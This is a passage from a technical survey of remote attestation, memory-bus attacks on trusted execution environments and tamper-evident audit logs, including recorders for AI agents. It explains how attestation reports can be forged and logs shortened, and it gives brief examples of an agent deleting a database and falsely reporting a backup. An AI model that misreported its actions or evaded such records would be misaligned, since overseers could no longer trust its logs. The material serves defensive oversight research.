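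The tool rediscovered all but one of the mismatches between model and implementation that Bognar and colleagues had reported for Sancus. It also found two new ones in the latest version, both related to restarts. Busi and colleagues also ran it on the successive repairs, showing how it could catch a patch that reintroduces an old fault.

A run that finds no attack gives only a probabilistic guarantee, because ALVIE can't try every sequence of actions. The result also applies only to the kinds of attacker and enclave that the analyst specified. If the analyst left out DMA, the results wouldn't cover an attacker with DMA, just as a written model that omitted it wouldn't.

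### Why the proofs are still useful

The proofs are still useful, because writing one can reveal faults before anyone exploits them. While verifying VRASED, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues discovered that SMART relied on the processor switching off interrupts instantly. In practice there was a short delay, during which an attacker could have obtained the secret key.

A theorem also gives testers a precise claim to try to refute. ALVIE's comparison of four machines comes directly from the statement Sancus_V's designers had tried to prove. Without that statement, Busi and colleagues would have had to decide for themselves which differences in behaviour counted as faults.

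Van Bulck argues for combining the two approaches, with formal models "guided and refined by inductive validation", meaning experiments on the implementation. The slides for *Exceptions Prove the Rule* recommend keeping the gap between model and implementation as small as possible and using proof assistants, which check each step by computer. Proof assistants would help with errors of reasoning in a pen-and-paper proof such as the one for Sancus_V, but VRASED's implementation had faults even though its proofs were already machine-checked.

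An engineer who wants to use VRASED on a new version of the MSP430 can test axioms A1 to A7 one at a time, and a failed test shows which part of the proof no longer applies. The axioms are less helpful for finding side channels because none of them covers how long an operation takes.

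## Attestation of data-centre processors

VRASED attests a few kilobytes of memory on a cheap microcontroller. Large AI models run on server processors and on GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation, often in another company's data centre. Suppose a regulator has certified release 4 of an AI system, and the operator wants to prove that its servers are running that release. Intel, AMD and Nvidia offer remote attestation that could help. Intel and AMD, like VRASED's designers, exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

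### From launch to a signed report

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor divides the hardware between them and can normally read all their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX turn a whole virtual machine into a trusted execution environment that the hypervisor cannot read. Intel's older SGX does the same for a single program. In each case, the processor encrypts the protected data before it leaves the chip.

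*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's version produces a report. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, hashes the virtual machine's initial contents at launch, and this hash is the measurement. When the virtual machine requests a report, the Secure Processor signs the measurement with a key derived from a secret that AMD set in the chip's fuses during manufacture. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key, and the chain of certificates ends at AMD's root key. The regulator checks the signature, the chain and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the reference value for release 4.

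Intel's chain has an extra link, as *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains. A protected program from Intel, the quoting enclave, creates the attestation key and signs the reports. A second Intel program certifies that key with its own key, and Intel issues a certificate for the second key. SGX and TDX both rely on this second program. The two programs keep their keys encrypted in the server's main memory, whereas AMD's Secure Processor does the signing itself.

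An Nvidia GPU with confidential computing, such as the H100, signs a separate report about its firmware and settings. Nvidia supplies the reference values and the certificate for the GPU's key. The GPU takes its instructions from a program on the main processor, so the regulator needs both the GPU's report and the main processor's report to learn what the GPU is computing.

The measurement covers what the processor loaded at launch. TDX also has four registers that software can update while the virtual machine runs, but SEV-SNP has no equivalent. If the operator loads the model's weights after launch, an SEV-SNP report covers them only indirectly, and only if the measured program checks their hash before using them. Otherwise the operator could swap the weights without changing the report.

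Even a complete measurement identifies the code but does not show that it is correct. Asad and colleagues point out that a virtual machine with a back door in its approved image still produces a valid report, and that an attacker can exploit a bug in a protected program just as they could on any other machine.

### Which code the reference value stands for

A measurement is a hash, so the regulator cannot tell from it what the program does. To connect the hash with reviewed source code, the regulator has to compile that code and obtain the same hash. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit. If the compiler writes the current date into the file, for example, the hash changes.

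In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the measurements of 115 deployments of trusted execution environments. This was impossible for 88 of them because the source code, the reference measurement or both were unpublished. The team compiled 25 of the remaining 27 without help. They reproduced the measurements of seven from public documentation and of three more with information from the developers. The other 105 deployments, or 91%, were not reproducible.

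Some causes of the mismatched builds were minor. Gramine's developers documented a build on one version of Linux but had made the official release on another. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework produced the right hash only when compiled in a folder with the same name as Microsoft's. Other causes were design choices. MongoDB-SGX and Nginx-SGX create a new certificate during every build, so no two builds match. The SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, includes a signature made with an undisclosed key, so users can read the source code but have to trust the developers that the deployed program was built from it.

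The 91% figure does not mean that these programs hide anything. Most of the deployments came from a single public list of SGX projects, and 27% were academic prototypes. None of the prototypes were reproducible, but 12% of the other 84 projects were. A regulator could reproduce more builds than Wilde and colleagues did by requiring the operator to hand over the source code and the build environment. Build tools also matter: three of the seven projects that used tools designed for reproducible builds passed the check, compared with about one in twenty of those that named no build system.

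Wilde and colleagues interviewed 12 developers of SGX software and found that ten neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility. Unless a certificate requires a reproducible build, its trusted base must include whoever compiled release 4.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

The encrypted data travel between the processor and the memory modules over wires called the memory bus. In 2025 researchers disclosed three attacks that use a small device placed on these wires.

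When server processors encrypt memory, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. According to Sakurai, this was a major root cause of both the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks. Someone watching the memory bus can't decrypt a value directly but can recognise it when it returns. The encryption also lacks a freshness check against physical attackers, so the processor can accept an old value as the current one. SGX on personal computers had stronger protections, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave them up when it increased the supported memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

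| Attack | Memory generation | Physical access | Equipment cost | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Inside the server, with a device that redirects memory traffic | About $50 | SGX: secrecy and integrity of protected memory, and secrecy of a key used for attestation. SEV-SNP: authenticity of attestation reports |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Inside the server, with a device that only reads memory traffic | Up to about $1,000 | SGX: secrecy of protected memory, including the attestation key |
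| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer generation | Inside the server, with a device that only reads memory traffic | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX: secrecy of attestation keys. SEV-SNP: secrecy of keys inside a virtual machine. Nvidia: assurance that the attested GPU is doing the work |

The figure for Battering RAM comes from its developers, as quoted in The Hacker News (2025). Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, says the devices for Battering RAM and WireTap cost between $50 and $1,000. In a conference abstract, De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) report that they used Battering RAM to implant persistent back doors in virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, despite AMD's latest firmware defences.

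Chuang and colleagues also changed the server's operating system, which an outsider would find difficult but an operator can do at any time. They used second-hand equipment within the reach of a hobbyist, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Physical attacks no longer need the laboratory and expensive instruments that some companies relying on trusted execution environments had argued were necessary. All three results are demonstrations by academic teams and do not show how often anyone has attacked a working data centre this way. An attack might also go unnoticed, since Battering RAM leaves no trace according to KU Leuven (2025), the university of several of its developers.

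### What one extracted key is worth

A remote verifier receives only data, a signature and a chain of certificates. Someone who has extracted a genuine key can put any measurement into a report, include the verifier's fresh nonce, and sign it on an ordinary computer. The regulator would receive the correct hash for release 4 under a genuine Intel certificate, while the servers ran something else. Checking the signature and the nonce would not expose the forgery, because both would be valid.

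Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level. The key belonged to the program that vouches for attestation keys, so they could approve keys of their own and forge reports for both SGX and TDX. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements and it still verified as UpToDate. The attack took about 15 minutes, according to the post.

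Revocation helps only after someone knows that the key has leaked. The TEE.fail team built a bot that issued fake reports with a genuine key, and Intel responded by updating its revocation lists. But the sample verification tool that came with the bot used a stored copy of the old list and would go on accepting the fakes, much as C2PA's validators went on accepting the Z6III's pictures. An operator who secretly extracts a key from its own server has no reason to tell anyone, so Intel would not know which certificate to revoke.

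### GPU reports from another computer

A GPU's report shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU, with certain firmware and settings, signed a particular nonce. It does not identify the virtual machine using the GPU. In normal use, a program in the virtual machine checks the GPU and sends data only to it. The link between the GPU and the virtual machine therefore depends on the main processor's report, which shows that the approved program is doing the checking.

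Chuang and colleagues broke this link by forging TDX reports. They presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from their own, then ran two applications without any protection from a trusted execution environment. Both applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation.

In the example, the operator could keep one GPU in its protected mode to answer the regulator's challenges while another GPU ran an uncertified model. Two valid reports, one from each chip, do not prove that the chips work together. Similarly, if an operator declares that it used no more than 1,000 GPUs, reports from 1,000 GPUs show that those chips exist, but not what each was computing or whether there were others. A verifier that recorded each GPU's identity would notice one GPU answering for many servers, but could miss a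 one-for-one substitution.

### "Out of scope"

Intel considers WireTap and Battering RAM outside what its memory encryption protects against, and did not plan to give them an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It advised anyone relying on a server to understand how the owner physically protects it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps this position for the newer memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also describes physical attacks as out of scope and says AMD plans no mitigations.

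Both vendors had documented this exclusion before the attacks. Intel cites a paper it published in 2021, and AMD cites a table in its technical paper on SEV-SNP. Asad and colleagues go further and argue that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. As with the braking car, a failed premise does not disprove a guarantee that depended on it. The remaining questions are who can make the premise fail and whether the certificate is supposed to protect against that party.

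Excluding physical attacks may be reasonable for a hospital that rents servers to analyse patient records. The hospital mainly fears hackers, other customers and administrators who could misuse the hypervisor remotely. A physical attacker would have to get past the data centre's guards and open the right server, and a provider that allowed this would risk losing its customers. The division of trust is still odd because, as Asad and colleagues note, the company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the building too. The hospital therefore trusts the company to guard the servers but not to run the hypervisor. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to the motherboard.

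Excluding physical attacks does not suit a certificate about the operator itself. When a regulator relies on such a certificate, the guards work for the operator, which can open its own servers at any time. To assume that it won't is to assume the honesty that the certificate was supposed to demonstrate. A test-ban monitor would have the same problem if it trusted the host state not to tamper with the borehole.

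Some blockchain services already had this problem. In BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month, attestation was supposed to remove the need to trust the people running the machines. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract secret settings and profit by trading ahead of users undetected.

Vendors sometimes defend against attacks they call out of scope. After the earlier BadRAM attack, AMD added a start-up memory check and included its completion in the attestation report. Battering RAM evaded this check because its device behaves normally during start-up and becomes malicious later. In December 2025 AMD released mitigations for a different physical attack, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that attack outside the threat model. "Out of scope" means that the vendor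 does not promise a fix, and a certificate should not assume that one will come.

### Software alone on first-generation SEV-SNP

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that lets an attacker forge attestation reports without access to the server's hardware. The attack extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, derive their attestation keys.

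AMD had designed these keys to survive a break-in to old firmware. In simplified form, the processor starts from a root seed T₂₅₅ and repeatedly applies a hash function:

Tᵢ₋₁ = Hash(Tᵢ)

Firmware with version number v receives a key derived from T_v. It can compute the seeds for older versions by continuing to hash, but it cannot reverse the hash to obtain the seeds for newer ones. For example, an attacker who breaks into version 20 can pose as version 19 but not as version 21. The verifier can therefore require version 21 and ignore what happened to machines that never installed it. However, anyone who learns T₂₅₅ can compute the key for every version.

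Shen and Qin obtained this root seed. They needed full control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware, which an administrator can do through a remote management interface. Both are already part of the usual threat model for these processors. With the seed, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, including one that fixes every known fault.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* responds to the first half of the attack. AMD calls this a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and that is impossible on modern firmware. The mitigation helps an owner who keeps a server's firmware up to date, but not a remote verifier who suspects the owner, because the owner can install the old firmware, extract the seed and then present reports that appear to come from modern firmware. Shen and Qin published the source code for the complete attack, so an owner would not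 have to rediscover it.

The tests covered one Milan model and did not show that later generations have the same fault. For a certificate about an operator, the cautious course is to reject all reports from Milan processors, because a forged report can show the same version number as a genuine report from a repaired machine.

Later generations have also had software faults. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack that uses malicious motherboard firmware to defeat SEV-SNP. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so the attack was in scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the fault a CVE number and lists mitigations for the affected products, some of which use the recent Zen 5 design. A certificate should therefore state the processor generation and minimum firmware version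 it requires, and someone has to revise both when researchers find a new fault.

### Evidence of where a machine is

The memory-bus attacks require access to the server, so several groups have tried to give the verifier evidence about who has that access. Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance, which supplements the processor's TDX report with a signed report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM, which can be a chip or a virtual version supplied by the cloud provider, records which software a machine started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM as part of its data centre. The two reports contain overlapping measurements of the same start-up, and the verifier checks that they match. This check is meant to prevent an attacker from combining a TDX report from a machine at home with a TPM report from a real data centre.

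Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google's cloud and proved that the protocol works even if the host's software is malicious. Their proof assumes the data centre is a disinterested third party that everyone trusts. They argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. That seems plausible for a large cloud company with thousands of customers, but much less so for an AI developer that owns its data centre and needs the regulator's approval.

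Sakurai's TEE Anchor is simpler. Each processor has a unique chip identifier, and the vendor's certificates tie its attestation key to that identifier. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing the machine's identifier. The verifier first checks the ordinary attestation report and then checks that the same identifier appears in the organisation's certificate. A key stolen from another machine fails the second check because its reports carry the wrong identifier. This check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, whereas a report from a physical TPM takes around 550 milliseconds.

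The signed certificate shows that the organisation has vouched for the chip, but not where the chip is now. If someone moves a server out of the building, the certificate remains valid until the organisation revokes it. Sakurai also excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, and makes the organisation responsible for keeping them out.

Other schemes differ mainly in who vouches for the machine.

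| Scheme | Who vouches | Processors | Use when the operator is under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider | Prototype on Intel TDX | Only if the provider is independent of the operator |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and, in emulation, Arm's equivalent | Only if the organisation is independent of the operator |
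| Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | None if the owner is the operator |
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | Only if the provider is independent of the operator |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Machines with a registered chip identifier | Some, because outsiders can inspect the machine when they register it |

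The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closest to what the regulator needs. According to Sakurai, its members keep a joint, append-only register that links chip identifiers to physical locations. Registration can involve a visit by members and tamper-evident radio tags, and new entries need a majority vote. This costs more than TEE Anchor, but the regulator does not have to rely on the operator's own evidence. A visit shows the server's condition only on that day, so afterwards the regulator depends on the tags, further visits or some other way of learning that someone has opened the server.

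None of these schemes solves the problem with Milan processors. Sakurai, discussing a related group of attacks, assumes that the verifier can detect any known firmware fault through ordinary attestation. Shen and Qin's attack exploits a known fault that ordinary attestation cannot reveal, because the attacker can forge the version number. If an administrator extracted the root seed from a server that the organisation had already registered, reports forged with it would carry the registered chip identifier, and TEE Anchor would accept them even though the server had never left the building.

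### Changes to the hardware

A lasting fix would require changing the encryption. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot do this on existing processors through an update, and they expect memory-bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They recommend research into encryption that varies its output each time and still works with a terabyte of memory. Sakurai, writing in September 2026, thinks it is unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Neither Intel nor AMD appears to have announced a processor with such a fix by early October.

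Intel says that the integrity mode in its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory traffic. Integrity checks detect altered data, so they are unlikely to stop a device that only reads the traffic. TEE.fail, which used such a device, worked on fifth-generation Xeons.

AMD's Zen 5 server processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which blocks a known software attack. But the encrypted data still cross the bus, and Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a virtual machine on such a processor. Until the encryption changes, a verifier who distrusts the operator needs physical evidence as well as a signed report, for example from regular inspections or from the tamper-detecting enclosures that some researchers propose for AI chips.

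## Hash-chained audit logs, including those of AI agents

An attestation report identifies the software on a server but doesn't show what that software has done since it started. Investigators get that information from an audit log, a list of events that a machine writes as it runs. Anyone who breaks into the machine has a reason to edit the log, and sometimes the machine's owner does too. Most tamper-evident logs rely on a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on all the entries before it.

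### Five temperature readings in a chain

Suppose a cold store for vaccines must stay below 8 °C. Its log contains readings m₁ to m₅, and for each reading the logger computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

starting from an agreed value h₀. To make the example easy to check by hand, let h₀ be 200, write temperatures in tenths of a degree, and let H keep the last three digits of 37 × hᵢ₋₁ + 11 × mᵢ. For the first reading, 37 × 200 + 11 × 41 = 7,851, so h₁ is 851.

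| Entry | Reading | Stored value | Recomputed value if someone changes 9.8 to 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 °C | 851 | 851 |
| 2 | 4.3 °C | 960 | 960 |
| 3 | 9.8 °C | 598 | 949 |
| 4 | 4.6 °C | 632 | 619 |
| 5 | 4.2 °C | 846 | 365 |

The third reading was too high. If someone changes it to 3.9 °C but does not change the stored values, a verifier who recomputes the chain gets different values for entries 3, 4 and 5. The three-digit version is easy to cheat because a reading of 109.8 °C would also give 598. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, which has a 256-bit output.

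Because computing the hash requires no secret, a manager can also replace the last three stored values with 949, 619 and 365, which makes the whole log consistent. But if an inspector wrote down 846 after the fifth reading, the forgery is detectable because the forged chain ends in 365 instead. With SHA-256, the manager could not feasibly find other readings that lead to the inspector's value.

Maniatis and Baker's *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* describes such a published value as a commitment to the contents and order of the whole log, which binds even a dishonest log keeper. The commitment covers only the entries made so far, so the manager can still invent the sixth reading.

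Checking an old entry against the latest value can take a long time, since a chain with one reading a minute has about 525,000 hashes after a year. Maniatis and Baker add shortcuts. Every second entry also includes the value from two entries earlier, every fourth entry the value from four entries earlier, and so on, so a proof needs a few dozen steps at most. Merkle trees shorten proofs by a similar amount.

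### Forward integrity

Many devices have nobody to collect their latest value every few minutes. Schneier and Kelsey, and separately Bellare and Yee, designed logs for devices that a verifier checks only occasionally and that an intruder may take over in between. Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis (2017), in *EmLog*, summarize both designs. The device and the verifier first agree on a secret key k₁. In simplified form, the device then computes a message authentication code for each entry and replaces the key using a one-way function F:

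tagᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, mᵢ), kᵢ₊₁ = F(kᵢ)

The device erases kᵢ before the next entry. The verifier has kept k₁ and can recompute every later key. An intruder who takes over the device after entry 500 finds k₅₀₁ and can compute k₅₀₂, but cannot reverse the one-way function F to obtain k₅₀₀. AMD's firmware seeds rely on the same one-way principle.

Bellare and Yee called this property forward integrity. If k₁ was secret and the device worked correctly until an intruder took it over after it had tagged entry n, the intruder has only a negligible chance of changing any of entries 1 to n without the verifier noticing. The guarantee covers only entries made between the agreement on k₁ by the device and the verifier and the intruder's takeover. It does not cover a device that someone had already compromised in the factory, and after the takeover the intruder can add any entry with a valid tag. Bellare and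 Yee's design changes the key at regular intervals, so an intruder can also alter entries made since the last key change.

The device must erase the old keys completely, because anyone who found a forgotten backup of k₁ could forge the whole log. The verifier could forge it too, as with the shared-key seismic stations. Later designs used public-key signatures to prevent this, but Shepherd and colleagues report that an attack recovered the secret keys of two families of such schemes, FssAgg and LogFAS.

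An attacker who copies one key can compute all the later keys in its chain. Shepherd and colleagues limit the damage by starting a new chain for each group of log blocks. The device derives a separate starting key for each chain from a root key inside a trusted execution environment.

### Why a shortened log can look complete

An intruder who takes over after entry 500 can delete entries 481 to 500. The remaining 480 entries still have valid tags, so a verifier who knows only k₁ cannot tell from the tags that any are missing. The intruder cannot forge a replacement for entry 481, because the device has erased k₄₈₁, so the shortened log must end at entry 480. The verifier will notice the missing readings if the device should have logged a temperature every minute, but if it logs only unusual events, the verifier could plausibly conclude that none occurred after entry 480.

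One defence is to replace the separate tags with a single running tag. The logger combines each new tag with the running tag, then discards the new tag. After 500 entries, the device holds only the running tag for all 500. An intruder who wants to cut the log to 480 entries needs the running tag as it was after entry 480 and cannot recompute it without the erased keys.

This works only if no old running tag is left on the disk. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that KennyLoggings, an earlier Linux system, stores its tags unencrypted beside the entries. An intruder can cut the log at any of these tags and present that tag as the current one. Under the paper's definition of security, this attack succeeds every time.

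### Crashing the machine to hide a deletion

Computers hold recent data in temporary memory before writing it to disk, so a crash can destroy the latest log entries. A crash can also leave the machine without a key. To replace a key, the machine writes the new one and deletes the old one, but the operating system may do the deletion first, and a crash before the write then destroys both. Since this damage can occur without tampering, a verifier has to accept it. In 2017 Blass and Noubir showed that an intruder can exploit this by deleting entries and keys and then crashing the machine.

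SLiC encrypts log entries and stores them in random order, so an intruder who sees the file only once cannot tell which entries are the latest. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) considers a stronger attacker, an insider who can choose events for the log and see the file after each one. This attacker can copy the file on Monday, restore the copy on Tuesday, delete the keys and crash the machine. SLiC does not prevent this, because the restored file is one that SLiC itself produced and its random order is valid.

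Avizheh and colleagues conclude that no scheme can stop this attacker if the verifier has only its own secret key and the scheme relies on no other assumptions. A machine that crashed by accident on Monday would leave the same data as the machine the insider rewound on Tuesday, so the verifier would have to accept one and reject the other with no way to tell them apart. Fawzi and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning about false sensors.

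Adding the assumption of a small protected memory for the keys avoids this result. The attacker cannot read this memory while the system runs normally, but can read and erase it after taking over. The memory is not enough by itself, because the attacker can erase it before the crash. Avizheh and colleagues therefore use two keys. The first changes with every entry. The second changes at random, on average once every m entries, and the attacker cannot tell when. A crash can destroy a key only while the device is replacing it, so an accidental crash rarely destroys the second key. If the second key is missing, the verifier rejects the log. The attacker therefore has to leave that key in place and shorten the log to a point that matches it.

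Let c be the number of recent entries that an ordinary crash could destroy. The attacker's chance of removing a further ℓ entries unnoticed is at most

(1 − 1/m)^ℓ × 1/(⌊c/m⌋ + 1)

where ⌊c/m⌋ is c/m rounded down. For example, with m = 10 and c = 20, the chance is about 12% for 10 further entries and 0.17% for 50. The scheme gives no protection to the 20 most recent entries, which could be the ones that matter most after an accident.

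A smaller m makes deletion harder but also increases the risk of rejecting an honest log. If an ordinary crash has probability α of destroying a key that is due for replacement, it has probability α²/m of destroying both keys. With α = 0.1 and m = 10, one crash in 1,000 destroys both. Adding a third key that also changes once every 10 entries on average, but on its own schedule, reduces the chance of losing every key to one in 100,000.

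A log keeper could instead send the latest state to outside storage. Avizheh and colleagues mention a blockchain but object that the logger would have to access it very often.

### Nitro: faster logging, but still a need for special hardware

Zhao and colleagues built Nitro, which logs system calls, programs' requests to the operating system's kernel, for example to open a file. They consider an intruder who gains full control of the machine and then tries to delete the evidence of the break-in. Many loggers queue events before protecting them, and an earlier study showed that an intruder can gain control quickly enough to alter the queue.

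Nitro computes each tag inside the kernel as soon as the event occurs. Its guarantee assumes that this happens before the intruder gains control, that the intruder cannot read the keys until then, and that nobody can recover an overwritten key. The auditor also needs a separate, trusted machine to check the log.

Zhao and colleagues call Nitro "co-designed" because they planned the collection, tagging and buffering of events together. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, automatically checked programs inside the kernel, so users do not have to recompile the kernel. Each processor core has its own key and running tag, so it does not have to wait for the others. In a test that simulated a mail server, entries averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger.

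Nitro occasionally saves an encrypted copy of the running tag. An intruder can't present this copy as the current tag, as one could in the attack on KennyLoggings, but an auditor can use it to find the point up to which the log is intact.

Zhao and colleagues measured overhead as the increase in processor time over running the same program without logging. QuickLog2, which they considered the best earlier tamper-evident system, added 15.9% to 895.1%. They report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better under heavy load and 2 to 10 times better with everyday applications such as web browsing. With the settings they chose, Nitro's average overhead in seven stress tests was below 32%.

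The evaluation also measured how many entries each system lost. eAudit is fast but has no cryptographic protection. Adding Nitro's tags to it without redesigning the rest of the system made it lose many entries.

| System | Tamper-evident? | Entries lost when compiling the Linux kernel | Entries lost in a read-and-write stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 30.9% | 98.0% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tags | Yes | 9.8% | 52.1% |
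| eAudit | No | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0.0% | 2.2% |

These losses matter for the completeness premise because an entry lost before tagging leaves no trace. An entry lost after tagging can make an untampered log fail verification. A forger has about a one in 18 billion billion chance of guessing one of Nitro's 64-bit tags, but in the hardest test about one entry in 46 was lost without any attack on the log. An attacker might also overload the machine to cause such losses.

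A variant called Nitro-R removes repeated events before tagging. If the same process makes the same call with the same arguments twice within a second, Nitro-R logs only the first. This removed 88% of redundant entries in the stress tests. Zhao and colleagues recommend the original Nitro for critical infrastructure and other uses that need higher log integrity.

In tests of two attack scenarios, with 20 runs each, Nitro detected every alteration and identified the unmodified entries. But software cannot stop an intruder from wiping the disk. The auditor would then know that someone had destroyed the log, but not what was in it. The Nitro paper therefore recommends combining tamper-evident logging with storage that the machine cannot rewrite, such as HardLog, which sends critical events to a separate circuit board. Nitro's tags would protect new entries during the short delay before they reached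 such a device, and most entries made before the break-in would survive.

Such hardware should also help against crashes, because entries already on the separate device would still be there. Nitro keeps its latest running tag in memory, and its security proof assumes that the auditor receives a final tag. If an intruder crashes the machine and the tag is lost, the auditor appears to be back in the position that Avizheh and colleagues describe.

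### Two proposals for AI agents

A list of system calls is a poor record of what an AI agent was trying to do. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes a working database, where investigators need to know which command ran, which safety rule checked it and whether a person approved it. The recorder intercepts each tool call and stores this information along with the result, the sources the agent had read, the software version and the origin of any delegated task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and because providers may forbid logging it.

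The recorder puts the entries in a hash chain. After every 100 entries, it publishes a 32-byte summary on a public blockchain, which has the same purpose as the inspector's note of 846.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the final entry, because no later entry depended on it. It also missed every "fork", in which an operator shows different people different histories with the same beginning. The full system detected every attack.

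The recorder added a median of about 48 microseconds per entry. It publishes a summary every 100 entries, so at one entry a second, up to 100 seconds of recent entries have no published summary. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the summaries for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network. Publishing every ten entries would shorten the gap to 10 seconds and raise the estimated cost to about $23. Most of the tests used artificial logs, and the real agent records contained only 38 events.

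*Right to History* describes a kernel for AI agents that run on a user's own computer. The kernel records about 400 actions a second, and a 448-byte proof can show that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 entries. The two designs rest on different assumptions.

| | Agent Flight Recorder | Right to History |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust assumptions | At least one of three: the published summaries stay available and unchanged; the verifier's keys and any outside observers are uncompromised; a copy of the log exists elsewhere from before the break-in | The kernel's code is correct, the hardware works correctly, and nobody can find two inputs with the same hash |
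| Limit of the guarantee | Entries written after someone takes over the computer may be false | An administrator of the computer can rewrite the log |
| What may be missing | Actions that bypass the recorder | Actions the agent does not submit, and attempts the kernel rejects |

"At least one of three" seems too generous, because a verifier without published summaries could not detect any of the forks in the fork test, however secure its own keys were. Bindschaedler and colleagues also say that detecting a shortened log after a break-in requires a copy elsewhere.

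The limit on administrators matters for *Right to History* because the owner of a personal computer is usually its administrator and could stop the kernel, edit the database and rebuild all the hashes. The log therefore protects the owner against the agent but gives an outsider little protection against the owner. The paper leaves publishing the hashes and running the kernel in a trusted execution environment for later work.

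### A false first entry

In the temperature example, if a faulty sensor had reported 3.9 °C instead of 9.8 °C, the logger itself would have computed 949, 619 and 365. The inspector would have written down 365, and every later check would have succeeded. The chain would then protect the false reading from correction just as it would a true one.

In *Right to History*, the agent runs a command itself, then sends the kernel a report with hashes of the input and output. The kernel checks the format of the hashes but not whether they match any real data. For example, an agent could delete a database, report a successful backup and make up the hashes. The kernel would number the entry, add it to the log and issue a receipt. A verifier could later confirm that the agent had reported a backup at that point in the log. This could help an investigator show that the report was false, but a certificate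 that depends on the backup needs other evidence that it happened.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder is better placed because it intercepts the tool's response instead of relying on the agent's account. However, they explicitly do not aim for completeness, so an operator could route an action around the recorder without leaving a gap in the chain. They suggest running the interception software in a trusted execution environment and attesting it, but an operator with physical access might still be able to forge the attestation report, as in the TEE.fail attack.

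*Right to History* claims completeness only for submitted actions within the agent's permissions and resource budget. In one test, 5 of 20 actions were attempts to write to a forbidden area. The kernel blocked all five and recorded none, although a safety investigator would probably want to know about them. The paper describes this as a trade-off and says the kernel could optionally record rejected attempts.

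Investigators could also compare an agent's reports with an independent log of system calls. A deletion recorded in that log but missing from the agent's reports would be suspicious. *Right to History* lists this as future work because it requires a reliable way to match low-level calls to the agent's actions.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 19 requires logs to be kept for at least six months, according to *Right to History*. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not require cryptographic tamper evidence. An automatically written log that the operator can edit therefore seems to comply with Article 12, though it would be weak evidence against that operator.

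*Right to History*, written in February 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the high-risk requirements become enforceable. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The logging duty for high-risk systems was therefore not yet in force in early October 2026.

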